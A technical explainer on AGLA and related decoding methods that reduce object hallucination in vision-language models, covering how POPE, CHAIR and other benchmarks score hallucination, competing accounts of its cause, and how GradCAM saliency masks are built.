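# Combining a model's outputs on full and saliency-masked images to reduce visual hallucination: AGLA and related methods

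## How vision-language models answer, and how their hallucinations are measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the same kind of unit in which the model receives text. The model can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. Sometimes it says an image contains an object that isn't there, an error called object hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) note in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* that some visually impaired people who read automatic captions prefer a correct caption to a complete one.

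*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (An, Tian and colleagues, 2024) proposes Assembly of Global and Local Attention (AGLA), a method to reduce object hallucination without changing the model. For each word, AGLA runs the model once on the full image and once on a copy with the less relevant regions blacked out, then adds the two sets of scores. Related methods subtract the second set, or switch between adding and subtracting.

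### From an image and a question to the next word

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is a typical vision-language model, and its version 1.5 is one of the models on which An and colleagues tested AGLA. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built the first LLaVA by connecting two existing networks, the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, with a projector. CLIP divides the image into square patches and outputs a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each patch. The projector, a single matrix in this first version, converts each feature vector into a visual token, which is a vector of the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings. Vicuna then processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence.

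Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first adjusted only the projector, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instructions with answers. They kept the vision encoder fixed throughout. A text-only GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers from captions and object positions, without access to the images themselves. Those images came from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday photographs with annotations for 80 object classes. COCO also supplies the images for much of the testing described below, so several benchmarks use scenes similar to those in the training data.

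LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. Each image becomes 576 visual tokens (*Visual Funnel*, 2025), which corresponds to a grid of 24 by 24 patches. The encoder and projector don't use the question, so these tokens are the same whether the user asks about a car or a cat. InstructBLIP, another model in the AGLA tests, compresses the image into 32 tokens with a component that also receives the prompt, so its visual tokens depend on the question.

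After processing the sequence, the language model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by a number above one widens those differences and concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits. A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the sequence. The model then computes new logits for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

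### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model is asked "Is there a car in the image?" about an image with no car, and it assigns a logit of 1.2 to "Yes" and 2.0 to "No". The margin, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", is −0.8. If we ignore all other tokens, softmax gives "Yes" a probability of about 31%. Greedy decoding therefore always answers "No", which is correct, but sampling answers "Yes" about 31% of the time.

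Doubling both logits changes the margin to −1.6 and lowers the probability of "Yes" to about 17%. Greedy decoding still outputs the same answer, but the error rate under sampling nearly halves. Temperature, a constant that divides all logits before softmax, has exactly this effect when set to 0.5. So does adding two similar sets of logits, which matters for AGLA because An and colleagues used sampling as their "Regular" baseline.

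Greedy decoding generally does better than sampling when a model is right much more often than wrong. But where the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling is occasionally right by chance. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists the known drawbacks of greedy decoding: it can miss a better sequence that begins with a less probable word, and it tends to produce repetitive text. These drawbacks don't apply when the whole answer is "Yes" or "No".

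### Object hallucination and decoding fixes

A model may report a car in a photograph of an empty road because roads and cars often appear together. An and colleagues use this pair to illustrate hallucination by association. Rohrbach and colleagues found a similar case in an older captioning model, which described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A language model that received only the preceding words of that caption also ranked "fork" first.

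Models are especially prone to inventing common objects. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, counted the invented objects in captions from four models. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the invented objects, averaged over images, were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with one.

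Researchers can try to reduce hallucination by training the model on better data, having a second model revise its text, or changing how the system chooses tokens from the model's output. The last approach, called a decoding fix, leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with access to the logits can add it to an existing model and remove it to restore the old behaviour.

AGLA builds on two earlier methods. In 2022 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding for text, which compares the token scores of a strong language model with those of a weak one and favours tokens that the strong model rates relatively higher. In 2023 Sicong Leng and colleagues adapted the idea to images as visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a single model and contrasts its scores for the original image with its scores for a distorted copy. AGLA followed in June 2024 and appeared at CVPR, a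 leading computer-vision conference, in 2025. It also runs the model a second time, but on a copy of the image that is meant to be helpful, so it adds the second set of scores where VCD subtracts them.

### POPE

The benchmark that appears most often in this literature is POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper. It asks questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO images. Each image comes with six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three rules:

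- **Random:** any object class that the annotators did not mark in the image.
- **Popular:** the most frequent classes in the dataset that are missing from the image.
- **Adversarial:** the missing classes that most often occur together with the objects that are present, such as the car on the road.

Each version has 3,000 questions, and the same 1,500 "Yes" questions appear in every version. An and colleagues also used versions built on two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, bringing the total to 27,000 questions. POPE is still used. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) and *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) both evaluate on it.

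Two numbers describe a model's behaviour on POPE completely, as long as it always answers one way or the other. The hit rate $H$ is the share of present objects to which it answers "Yes", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of absent objects to which it does so. Because the questions are balanced, the usual scores follow directly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + H - F}{2}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2H}{1 + H + F}$$

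Recall is another name for $H$, and precision is $H/(H+F)$. Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main score, but a model that answers "Yes" to everything has an F1 of 66.7% even though its accuracy is only 50%. In their first tests, the original LLaVA answered "Yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and scored an F1 of 66.98. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues attributed this tendency to a lack of short-answer questions in the training data. They added such questions and reported F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the three versions for their 7-billion-parameter model.

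F1 also changes when a model simply becomes more inclined to answer "Yes". A model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has an accuracy of 85% and an F1 of 84.2%. If both rates rise by eight points, accuracy stays at 85% but F1 rises to 85.4%. To judge whether a decoding method helps the model tell present objects from absent ones, a reader needs both rates, or at least accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers alongside F1.

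Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than caption-based measures because LLaVA's F1 varied little across four wordings of the question (a standard deviation of 0.78 points). This is arguably weak evidence, since all four scores lay between 66.67 and 68.65, close to what a model would score by always answering "Yes".

There is better evidence that POPE answers match what models write. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "No" appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did.

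POPE tests only whether an object exists, not its colour, number or position. The question also names the object, so the benchmark measures whether a model accepts a suggestion. This is easier to score than what the model would mention unprompted.

### Errors in POPE's labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus. Of the "Yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "No" answers. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had overlooked people in the background. A typical ambiguous case is a teddy bear, which might or might not count as a "bear".

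This lopsided error favours models that answer "Yes" freely. A model that identified every object correctly would be marked wrong on at least 9.3% of the questions originally labelled "Yes", or about 140 of 1,500. InternVL2.5-26B, which led the original ranking, was marked wrong on only 98, so it must have answered "Yes" about at least 40 or so objects that are not there. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and ranked 17 models again. The table shows five of them, with F1 averaged over the three versions.

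| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

The models that rose were the more cautious ones, because many of their supposed misses had been correct. On the random version, the number of false alarms nearly doubled for most models after the correction, which casts doubt on small differences on that version. In *SpecLook* (2026), POPE marked wrong 234 answers that the system gave after a single look at the image. The new labels make 137 of these correct and remove 41 as ambiguous. The system had judged these answers safe to give early, so label errors probably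 make up a larger share of them than of mistakes in general.

AGLA predates RePOPE, so its POPE scores use the original labels. RePOPE corrects labels only for the COCO images, not those from A-OKVQA or GQA. The corrections do not make the test much harder, since many models exceed 90% on both present and absent objects.

### MME and ROPE

MME (Fu, Chen et al., 2023) also uses yes-or-no questions, written by hand to avoid leaked answers, but it pairs them so that each image has one question whose answer is "Yes" and one whose answer is "No". Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and accuracy+ is the percentage of images for which both answers are correct. Random guessing yields 50% accuracy and 25% accuracy+. A model that always answers "Yes" also gets 50% accuracy, but its accuracy+ is zero, so MME penalises this bias far more heavily than POPE's F1 does.

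The score for each of MME's 14 subtasks is the sum of the two percentages, up to 200. Ten subtasks test perception, for a maximum of 2,000, and four test reasoning, for a maximum of 800. An and colleagues focus on existence, count, position and colour, which test more than whether an object is present. Each of these subtasks has only 30 images and 60 questions, so one changed answer can shift its score by five points, and a ten-point gap between two methods may be due to just two answers.

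The Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation (ROPE) asks a model to name objects instead of answering "Yes" or "No". In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew boxes around five objects in an image and asked the model to name each from a list of 50 classes. In some tests the five objects all belong to one class, and in others they all differ. A third arrangement puts four objects of one class before a fifth of another, to catch models that simply repeat their answers. A further set mixes classes at random. On images from datasets' training portions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6 named 67.5% of objects correctly when all five were of the same class and 8.0% when all five differed.

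Every box in ROPE contains a real object, so an error there is a wrong name for something present, which differs from affirming a car on an empty road. A higher ROPE score can reflect better following of the required answer format as well as better recognition. One variant of the model CogVLM scored zero on the sets of identical objects, then 13.5% once Chen and colleagues forced its output into that format.

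### CHAIR and LLaVA-Bench

The standard measure for free captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues' 2018 paper. A program finds words for any of COCO's 80 object classes, using a synonym list that maps "player" to "person", for example. It then compares the mentioned objects with those that annotators outlined or that people mentioned in their own captions of the image. The object rate, CHAIR-I, is the share of mentioned objects that are absent. The sentence rate, CHAIR-S, is in current practice the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, but the image has no bench, the caption's object rate is one third and it counts fully towards the sentence rate.

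CHAIR counts invented objects that a model mentions without being asked about them, which POPE cannot do, but its scores are sensitive to caption length. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", the captions averaged 64.3 words and the sentence rate was 32.7%. When they asked for "a brief description", the average length rose to 90.7 words and the sentence rate to 62.7%. A method could lower both CHAIR rates just by making the model mention less. Researchers therefore also report recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions, which *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes as a guard against this. CHAIR does not count invented objects outside the 80 classes. An and colleagues used 500 images, and at that size a sentence rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

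LLaVA-Bench uses open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers. An and colleagues used the "in the wild" part, which has 24 images and 60 questions (*Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2023), and had GPT-4 score the accuracy and detail of each answer out of ten. This test covers kinds of images and errors that COCO's object classes leave out, but the sample is very small and the results depend on GPT-4's judgement. The scores also combine invented objects with every other fault in an answer, so they cannot give a rate of hallucination.

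## Does poor attention to the relevant region cause hallucination?

An and colleagues based AGLA on a hypothesis they call attention deficiency. A language model uses attention to pass information between tokens. In each layer, a token receives information from the tokens before it, and more from those with larger attention weights. The weights on the visual tokens form an attention map, which researchers can lay over the image to see which parts the model draws on. An and colleagues argue that most of the weight falls on the same "global" features whatever object the question is about, so the model misses the "local" features that would show whether the object is there.

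If models hallucinate because they attend poorly to the relevant region, masking the irrelevant regions should correct many errors. If the errors have another cause, masking may leave them uncorrected or add new ones.

### The evidence for attention deficiency

An and colleagues offer three observations, the first from attention maps of a sample image, recorded while the model answers questions about different objects. The maps look alike whether the object is present or absent. When the model receives masked copies of the image instead, the maps differ from question to question and centre on the region related to the object.

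These maps show how the model's attention weights are distributed over the image, but not whether this distribution causes wrong answers. The change in attention on the masked copies is also weak evidence, because the mask blacks out much of what the model could otherwise attend to.

There is another explanation for the fixed pattern. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, studied visual tokens that receive high attention at the same positions regardless of the word being processed, and they cite An and colleagues among those who had reported this. These "sink" tokens have extreme values in the same few dimensions of their internal representation as the marker that opens a text sequence, which also attracts heavy attention while carrying little meaning. Removing the sinks had no significant effect on the model's performance. The maps may therefore look alike mainly because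 the sinks dominate them, while the model relies on smaller weights elsewhere. However, moving attention from the sinks to other visual tokens improved results on several kinds of task, including hallucination tests, so better-placed attention can help even if the sinks themselves do little harm.

Second, models make more errors on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often accompany the ones present. With ordinary sampling on COCO images, LLaVA-1.5 had a false-alarm rate of about 6% on the random version and 15% on the adversarial one, calculated from the precision and recall that An and colleagues report. This shows that associations between objects contribute to the errors, but misplaced attention need not be the reason, since a model that had merely learned which objects go together would show the same increase.

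Averaged over the three image collections, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 5.1 points on both the random and the adversarial questions. It raised InstructBLIP's accuracy by 6.9 points on the random questions and 4.9 on the adversarial ones. If AGLA worked mainly by hiding distracting context, it should have helped most on the adversarial questions.

The third observation comes closest to a test of cause, because An and colleagues changed the input. When they replaced the original image with the masked view, without combining any scores, accuracy on COCO's popular version rose from 81.88% to 83.53%, or about 50 more correct answers out of 3,000. The removed regions were evidently not essential for most of these questions, and may have caused some wrong answers.

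But the gain could have other sources. The mask comes from a separate matching model, which adds its own information about the image and the question. Both accuracy figures also come from sampling, so the masked view may only have widened the margin on answers the model already favoured. Replacing the image with a randomly masked one would be a useful control. The closest result is for the full method, which scored 83.56% with a random mask and 86.12% with the guided mask. Mask placement matters in the full method, but this comparison includes the effect of adding two sets of scores.

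### The language-prior account

VCD is based on a different explanation of hallucination. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to the language prior, meaning the words that usually follow in text, and to statistical bias in the image data, in which some objects are very common or often appear together. The model learns both in training, and they override the visual evidence when it is weak.

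Leng and colleagues tested this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to images. In a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" fell as the noise grew, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models more likely to invent common objects and, when the image contained a dining table, objects that often appear with one. The experiments show that expectations about typical colours and objects dominate when the image becomes hard to read. They are less informative about clear images, where the model may fail for other reasons, and about masks that leave part of the image untouched.

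Two studies found errors that poor attention doesn't explain. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details of altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals, yet often gave the answer that fit the usual version. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes a similar gap between attention and answers, but highlighting the attended evidence improved the answers. A mask might therefore help even when the model already attends to the right place.

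When a model is asked about a car in an image of an empty road, masking the road could help under either account. If the road distracts the model, hiding it should lead to a correct "No". If the model relies on expectations when evidence is weak, hiding part of the image should make a false "Yes" more likely, as noise does, unless the mask hides the cue for the expectation, which here is the road. The two accounts differ more clearly when the mask removes useful evidence but leaves the cue visible.

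Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured how strong such cues are. For POPE questions about objects that were present, they removed the object from the image by blacking out its exact shape, blacking out the box around it, or having an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of questions to which three of the models they tested still answered "Yes".

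| Model | Original image | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |

A black silhouette can still reveal what the object was, so the last two columns are more informative. In both, the rest of the scene was often enough to produce a "Yes". Without any image, accuracy fell to near chance and the margin indicated little preference for either answer. On POPE, the expectation therefore seems to depend mostly on the visible scene, not on the wording of the question alone. A mask could therefore help, although hiding the scene also removes support for correct "Yes" answers.

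Lan and colleagues also found that randomly discarding 75% of the visual tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by only about 3%. A model can evidently do well on POPE with a badly degraded image, so the good score of AGLA's masked view doesn't prove that the model attended more to the relevant region.

### Attention to real and invented objects

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how much attention words for real and invented objects gave to the image. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and used CHAIR to label the objects it mentioned as real or invented. In layers 20 to 27, where object words drew most heavily on the image, they found no systematic difference in attention between the two groups. The supplement reports the same result for three more models, with slightly different layers.

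The authors list AGLA among the works whose attention-based explanation they consider incomplete. However, they compare the total amount of attention to the image, whereas An and colleagues' claim is mainly about where that attention goes. The amount may also matter in other layers. In the same study, a detector that uses attention in layers 5 to 18 found 72% of the invented objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were invented.

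To examine where the model attended, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a visual token's internal representation to convert it into words. For a real suitcase, the most attended patches produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For an invented handbag, the model attended to folds of clothing, and the patches produced "bottle". Flagging every object word that didn't match any of its three most attended patches caught 80% of the invented objects, with a precision of 79%. The content of the attended patches is thus a better guide to whether an object is invented than the total attention they receive, at least for this model. The check was less accurate on Qwen2-VL-7B, where the logit lens gives readable words only in the last layer or two.

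Wang and colleagues then masked the most attended patches and had the model describe the image again. Some invented objects disappeared, typically those linked to a blurred or ambiguous area, such as a round, ceramic-looking patch that the model had called a bowl. The authors call these visual-uncertainty errors. Other invented objects, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, remained while attention moved elsewhere. They call these contextual-prior errors. The ratio between the two groups was about two to one.

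This ratio is only a rough estimate. A new description can omit an object for reasons unrelated to the hidden patch, which would inflate the first group. In the second group, the mask left most of the kitchen visible, so the rest of the image may still have caused the error. The test separates errors that depend on one patch from errors that don't, but this doesn't fully separate visual errors from language errors.

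Masking reduced hallucination. Applying it to every word the check had flagged lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 34.2%. A second remedy, which uses the words decoded from the most attended patch to correct the model's scores, lowered the share to 40.8% on its own. Masking first and then using the second remedy on the remaining errors lowered it to 26.8%. On AMBER, a separate benchmark of 1,004 annotated images, the full method's descriptions mentioned 51.2% of the annotated objects, compared with 51.0% for greedy decoding, so they were no less complete.

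In these experiments, Wang and colleagues hide the patches the model attends to most. AGLA does the opposite, keeping the regions that the matching model scores as most relevant and hiding others, so the success of Wang and colleagues' mask is not evidence for AGLA's.

### Removing visual evidence to detect hallucination

If hallucinations come from the language prior, the probability of an invented word should depend little on the image. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, tested this by running the model twice on the same text, once with the image and once with its visual features set to zero. For each word $w$ they computed

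$$\Delta(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{image}, \text{text}) - \log P(w \mid \text{no image}, \text{text})$$

A value near zero means the image made little difference. Over 30 COCO images, LLaVA-1.5's average fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second, which means the image made a word about 1.5 times as likely in the first half and 1.07 times as likely in the second. For the model Shikra, the average fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

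This fits the idea that the model relies more on language and less on the image as a caption grows, but there is a more benign explanation. The earlier words describe the image, so the run without the image also receives a good deal of information about it. A correct caption would probably show some decline too.

The score separates real from invented objects poorly. On 100 images, it averaged 0.211 for real objects and 0.185 for invented ones. The AUROC, the chance that a random invented object has a more suspicious score than a random real one, was 0.574; guessing would give 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a diagnostic heuristic, not proof of a cause.

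Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, removed only part of the image. They measured how much the attention map changes from one layer to the next, which they call drift, and took the map from just before the largest change. They then greyed out the 30% of the image with the most attention on that map and measured how much the probability of the same word fell. The probability should fall more for a real object than for an invented one. A small network, trained on labelled captions, combined the drift with the probabilities before and after masking. The table gives the AUROC on COCO captions for this network and for an earlier method that uses only the word's original probability.

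| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drift | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.863 |
| Probabilities before and after masking | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.578 |
| Drift and masking combined | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| Original probability only | 0.715 | 0.636 | 0.618 |

Masking added little to the original probability as a predictor of hallucination, and on InternVL the result was worse. Masking the most attended area did work better than masking a random, central or little-attended one. Attention drift, meaning how much the attention map changes between layers, was far more informative, but this doesn't show that unstable attention causes hallucination.

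The weak results of both tests make sense if Wang and colleagues are right that most invented objects depend on a particular patch of the image. Removing the visual evidence would then lower the probability of real and invented objects alike, so the drop would do little to distinguish them.

### Which errors a mask could repair

A mask that keeps the relevant region, as AGLA's does, is best suited to errors caused by the surrounding scene. If a model wrongly reports a car because the image shows a road, a mask that hides the road removes the cue. This depends on the matching model treating the road as irrelevant to "car", which is uncertain because the two so often appear together. The same kind of mask could also help a model find a real object that is small or surrounded by clutter.

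AGLA is poorly suited to errors that start from a patch that looks like something else. If the question is about a bowl, a round, ceramic-looking area that isn't a bowl is probably the part of the image that best matches the text, so AGLA would tend to keep it. Hiding that patch would remove the error, but a method would first have to identify it as misleading. The matching model could help only if it doesn't also mistake the patch for a bowl.

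Masking the image cannot remove an expectation that comes from the text alone, such as a word that the earlier part of a caption makes likely. Hiding more of the image could even strengthen the influence of that expectation. The model would then make the same error on the masked image as on the full one, and adding the two sets of scores would reinforce the error.

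## Making the masked image with GradCAM

AGLA can remove a misleading cue only if its mask covers that cue, so it depends heavily on how it ranks the regions of an image. A separate matching model, BLIP-ITM, scores how well the image fits the prompt. GradCAM, a technique for explaining a network's output, traces this score back to individual regions, and AGLA blacks out those that contributed least. This procedure doesn't use the vision-language model, and neither model needs further training.

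### The matching model

BLIP is a group of networks for images and text from Salesforce, and ITM stands for image-text matching. Like CLIP's image encoder, BLIP-ITM's produces a feature vector for each patch. The text encoder processes the prompt and takes in the patch features through cross-attention, in which text tokens receive information from an image. The output is a number that measures the similarity between an image $v$ and a text $t$. Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022) write it as $\text{sim}(v,t)$ in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, and An and colleagues use the same notation.

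To learn such a score, a network needs examples of texts that don't fit the image. In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) trained ALBEF, BLIP's predecessor, to classify image-text pairs as matched or not matched, with a softmax over the two options. They took the wrong texts from the same training batch and favoured those most similar to the image. These "hard negatives" describe similar scenes but differ in detail, so ALBEF couldn't reject them by general topic alone. This training should help a matching model reject "a car on a road" for a picture of an empty road, although ordinary captions seldom mention what an image lacks.

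The matching model may have been trained on some of the test images. Tiong and colleagues note that the original BLIP-ITM received extra training on captions from COCO's 2017 training set, which overlaps with the images in two question-answering benchmarks. They retrained it on the 2014 training set to avoid the overlap. An and colleagues' code uses COCO's 2014 validation images, which one of those benchmarks, VQAv2, also uses for its validation questions. If AGLA uses the original BLIP-ITM, the model was probably trained on captions of some POPE images, and its maps may be better on these than on new photographs.

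### From attention weights to a relevance map

Suppose the prompt has $M$ tokens and the image has $K$ patches. In each cross-attention head, BLIP-ITM computes a table of weights with one row per token and one column per patch:

$$C = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_T W_V^\top Y^\top}{\sqrt{D_t}}\right)$$

$X$ contains the feature vectors of the tokens and $Y$ those of the patches. The learned matrices $W_T$ and $W_V$ make the two kinds of vector comparable, and $D_t$ is the number of entries in a token's vector. The softmax runs over the patches, so each row of $C$ sums to one. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to patch $j$. A layer has $H$ heads, each with its own $W_T$, $W_V$ and $C$.

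Attention weights alone are an unreliable guide to relevance. Tiong and colleagues point out that researchers can remove many heads from such networks with little loss in performance, which suggests that some of the weights carry little information. They therefore combine each weight with its gradient, the rate at which the similarity score would rise if that weight increased slightly. If $G_{ij}^{(h)}$ stands for the gradient that belongs to the weight $C_{ij}^{(h)}$ in head $h$, AGLA uses the same formula to give patch $j$ a correlation score:

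$$\text{cor}(j) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_{ij}^{(h)} \max\left(G_{ij}^{(h)},\, 0\right)$$

If more attention to a patch would lower the similarity score, the gradient is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. Otherwise, the formula multiplies the gradient by the attention weight. It then sums the products over all tokens and averages over the heads. A patch gets a high correlation score only if the text attends to it and this attention raises the similarity score.

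A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. An image has four patches, showing a car, a road, a tree and the sky. The model has one head, and the prompt has two tokens, "there" and "car".

| | Car patch | Road patch | Tree patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from "there" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Gradient for "there" | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Attention from "car" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
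| Gradient for "car" | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Correlation score | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

The score of the car patch is 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.41. The sky receives the same total attention as the car, 0.60, but most of it comes from "there" and has a negative gradient, so weighting by the gradients ranks the sky almost last.

The sum includes every token of the prompt. In "Is there a car in the image?", only "car" identifies the object, and the other words are the same in every question of this form. These words can attract a lot of attention in cross-attention models. The gradients should remove much of this attention, but whatever remains shifts the map towards regions unrelated to the object.

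### Where the method comes from

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 to explain the decisions of convolutional networks. These networks represent an image as a stack of channels, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM adds the channels together, weighting each by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and keeps the positive part as a heatmap.

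Selvaraju also co-authored the ALBEF paper, which applied the idea to cross-attention maps instead of channels. The paper tested the heatmaps on RefCOCO+, a dataset of phrases that refer to particular objects in images. ALBEF was not trained on the objects' positions. For each phrase, the paper used the heatmap to rank candidate boxes from an object detector. The accuracy was 58.5% on the validation set, compared with 34.3% for the best earlier method the paper lists. Heatmaps from the image encoder's own attention, before any cross-attention with the text, reached 51.6%.

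Tiong and colleagues used the maps to let a text-only language model answer questions about images. For each caption, their system sampled 20 patches, favoring those with higher scores, and a captioning model described only those patches. The language model then answered the question from 100 such captions. Accuracy on VQAv2 was 62.1%, compared with 58.4% when the system sampled patches at random and 58.6% when the captioner received all of them. The maps therefore identified regions that were useful to other networks, and AGLA needs them to do the same.

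AGLA uses a masked image instead of captions and hides much less of the image. Tiong and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they sampled more patches, because the added patches were less relevant. Their result supports GradCAM's ranking of patches more than it supports AGLA's choice to keep more of them.

The map also depends on which cross-attention layer is used. The ALBEF paper uses the third of six layers, which it describes as specialised in locating objects. Tiong and colleagues used the eighth layer of BLIP, and when they tried others, accuracy on VQAv2 varied by up to 3%, with no clear pattern. An and colleagues refer only to "the cross-attention layer". Their repository's README gives neither the layer nor BLIP-ITM's input image size, so anyone reproducing the masks has to find both in the code.

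Image size determines how finely the map can divide a scene. At ALBEF's fine-tuning resolution of 384 by 384 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, a map would have 24 by 24 scores, and a distant bird might cover only one or two patches.

### How much of the image to hide

AGLA hides a share of the image equal to $\text{sim}(v,t)/2$, starting with the parts that have the lowest correlation scores. An and colleagues reason that a high similarity score means the matching model has found what the prompt mentions, so the method can safely hide more of the rest. Accuracy fell when they hid the same share of every image, which they attribute to ignoring the matching model's confidence.

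If the similarity score is a probability, as in ALBEF, the mask covers at most half of the image. In the four-patch example, a score of 1.0 would hide the tree and the sky, and a score of 0.5 would hide only the tree. The road would stay visible either way because it ranks second. AGLA can only remove cues in the bottom half of the ranking, and in practice they must rank even lower because the score is usually below one.

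The similarity score is also a poor measure of the object's size. A car that fills the frame and a car in the distance can both match the prompt well. Hiding nearly half of the image would black out part of the close car. A well-fitted mask for the distant car would hide almost everything else, but AGLA keeps at least half of the scene. A rule based on the map itself, such as keeping the smallest area that holds a given share of the total correlation score, would adapt better to size but would ignore the matching model's confidence.

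### Black pixels and other ways to hide a region

Once AGLA has chosen the regions, it sets the red, green and blue values of each pixel in them to zero. An and colleagues compared this pixel-level mask with several alternatives:

- **Patch-level masking** blacks out whole patches according to their scores. An and colleagues consider this too coarse, presumably because a patch on an object's edge contains both the object and its surroundings.
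- **Soft masking** multiplies each pixel by its score in the map, so less relevant regions become darker without a sharp boundary.
- **Feature-level masking** leaves the image intact and masks the vision encoder's output.
- **Random masking** blacks out pixels regardless of the map.

Soft masking can hide useful detail because the scores vary widely. If the highest-scoring patch in the four-patch example keeps full brightness, the road keeps about 20% of its brightness and the sky about 2%. The car would be bright and the rest of the picture almost black, even though the scores were meant mainly to rank the patches.

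With feature-level masking, the features that remain can still contain information about the masked regions, because self-attention inside the vision encoder passes information between patches. An and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this leakage. Removing patches before the encoder's first layer would in principle avoid both leakage and black pixels, but it isn't among their variants.

The guided variants performed similarly. Pixel-level masking gave about ten more correct answers out of 3,000 than patch-level masking, so the exact shape of the mask seems to matter much less than whether the map guides the masking.

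All the variants that alter pixels have a problem called missingness bias. A vision encoder has no value for "nothing here", so it processes a black area as part of the picture. The area might resemble a night sky, a dark object or a screen. Its outline can also reveal what it covers, as Lan and colleagues found with blacked-out silhouettes. AGLA's mask could therefore introduce false cues while removing real ones.

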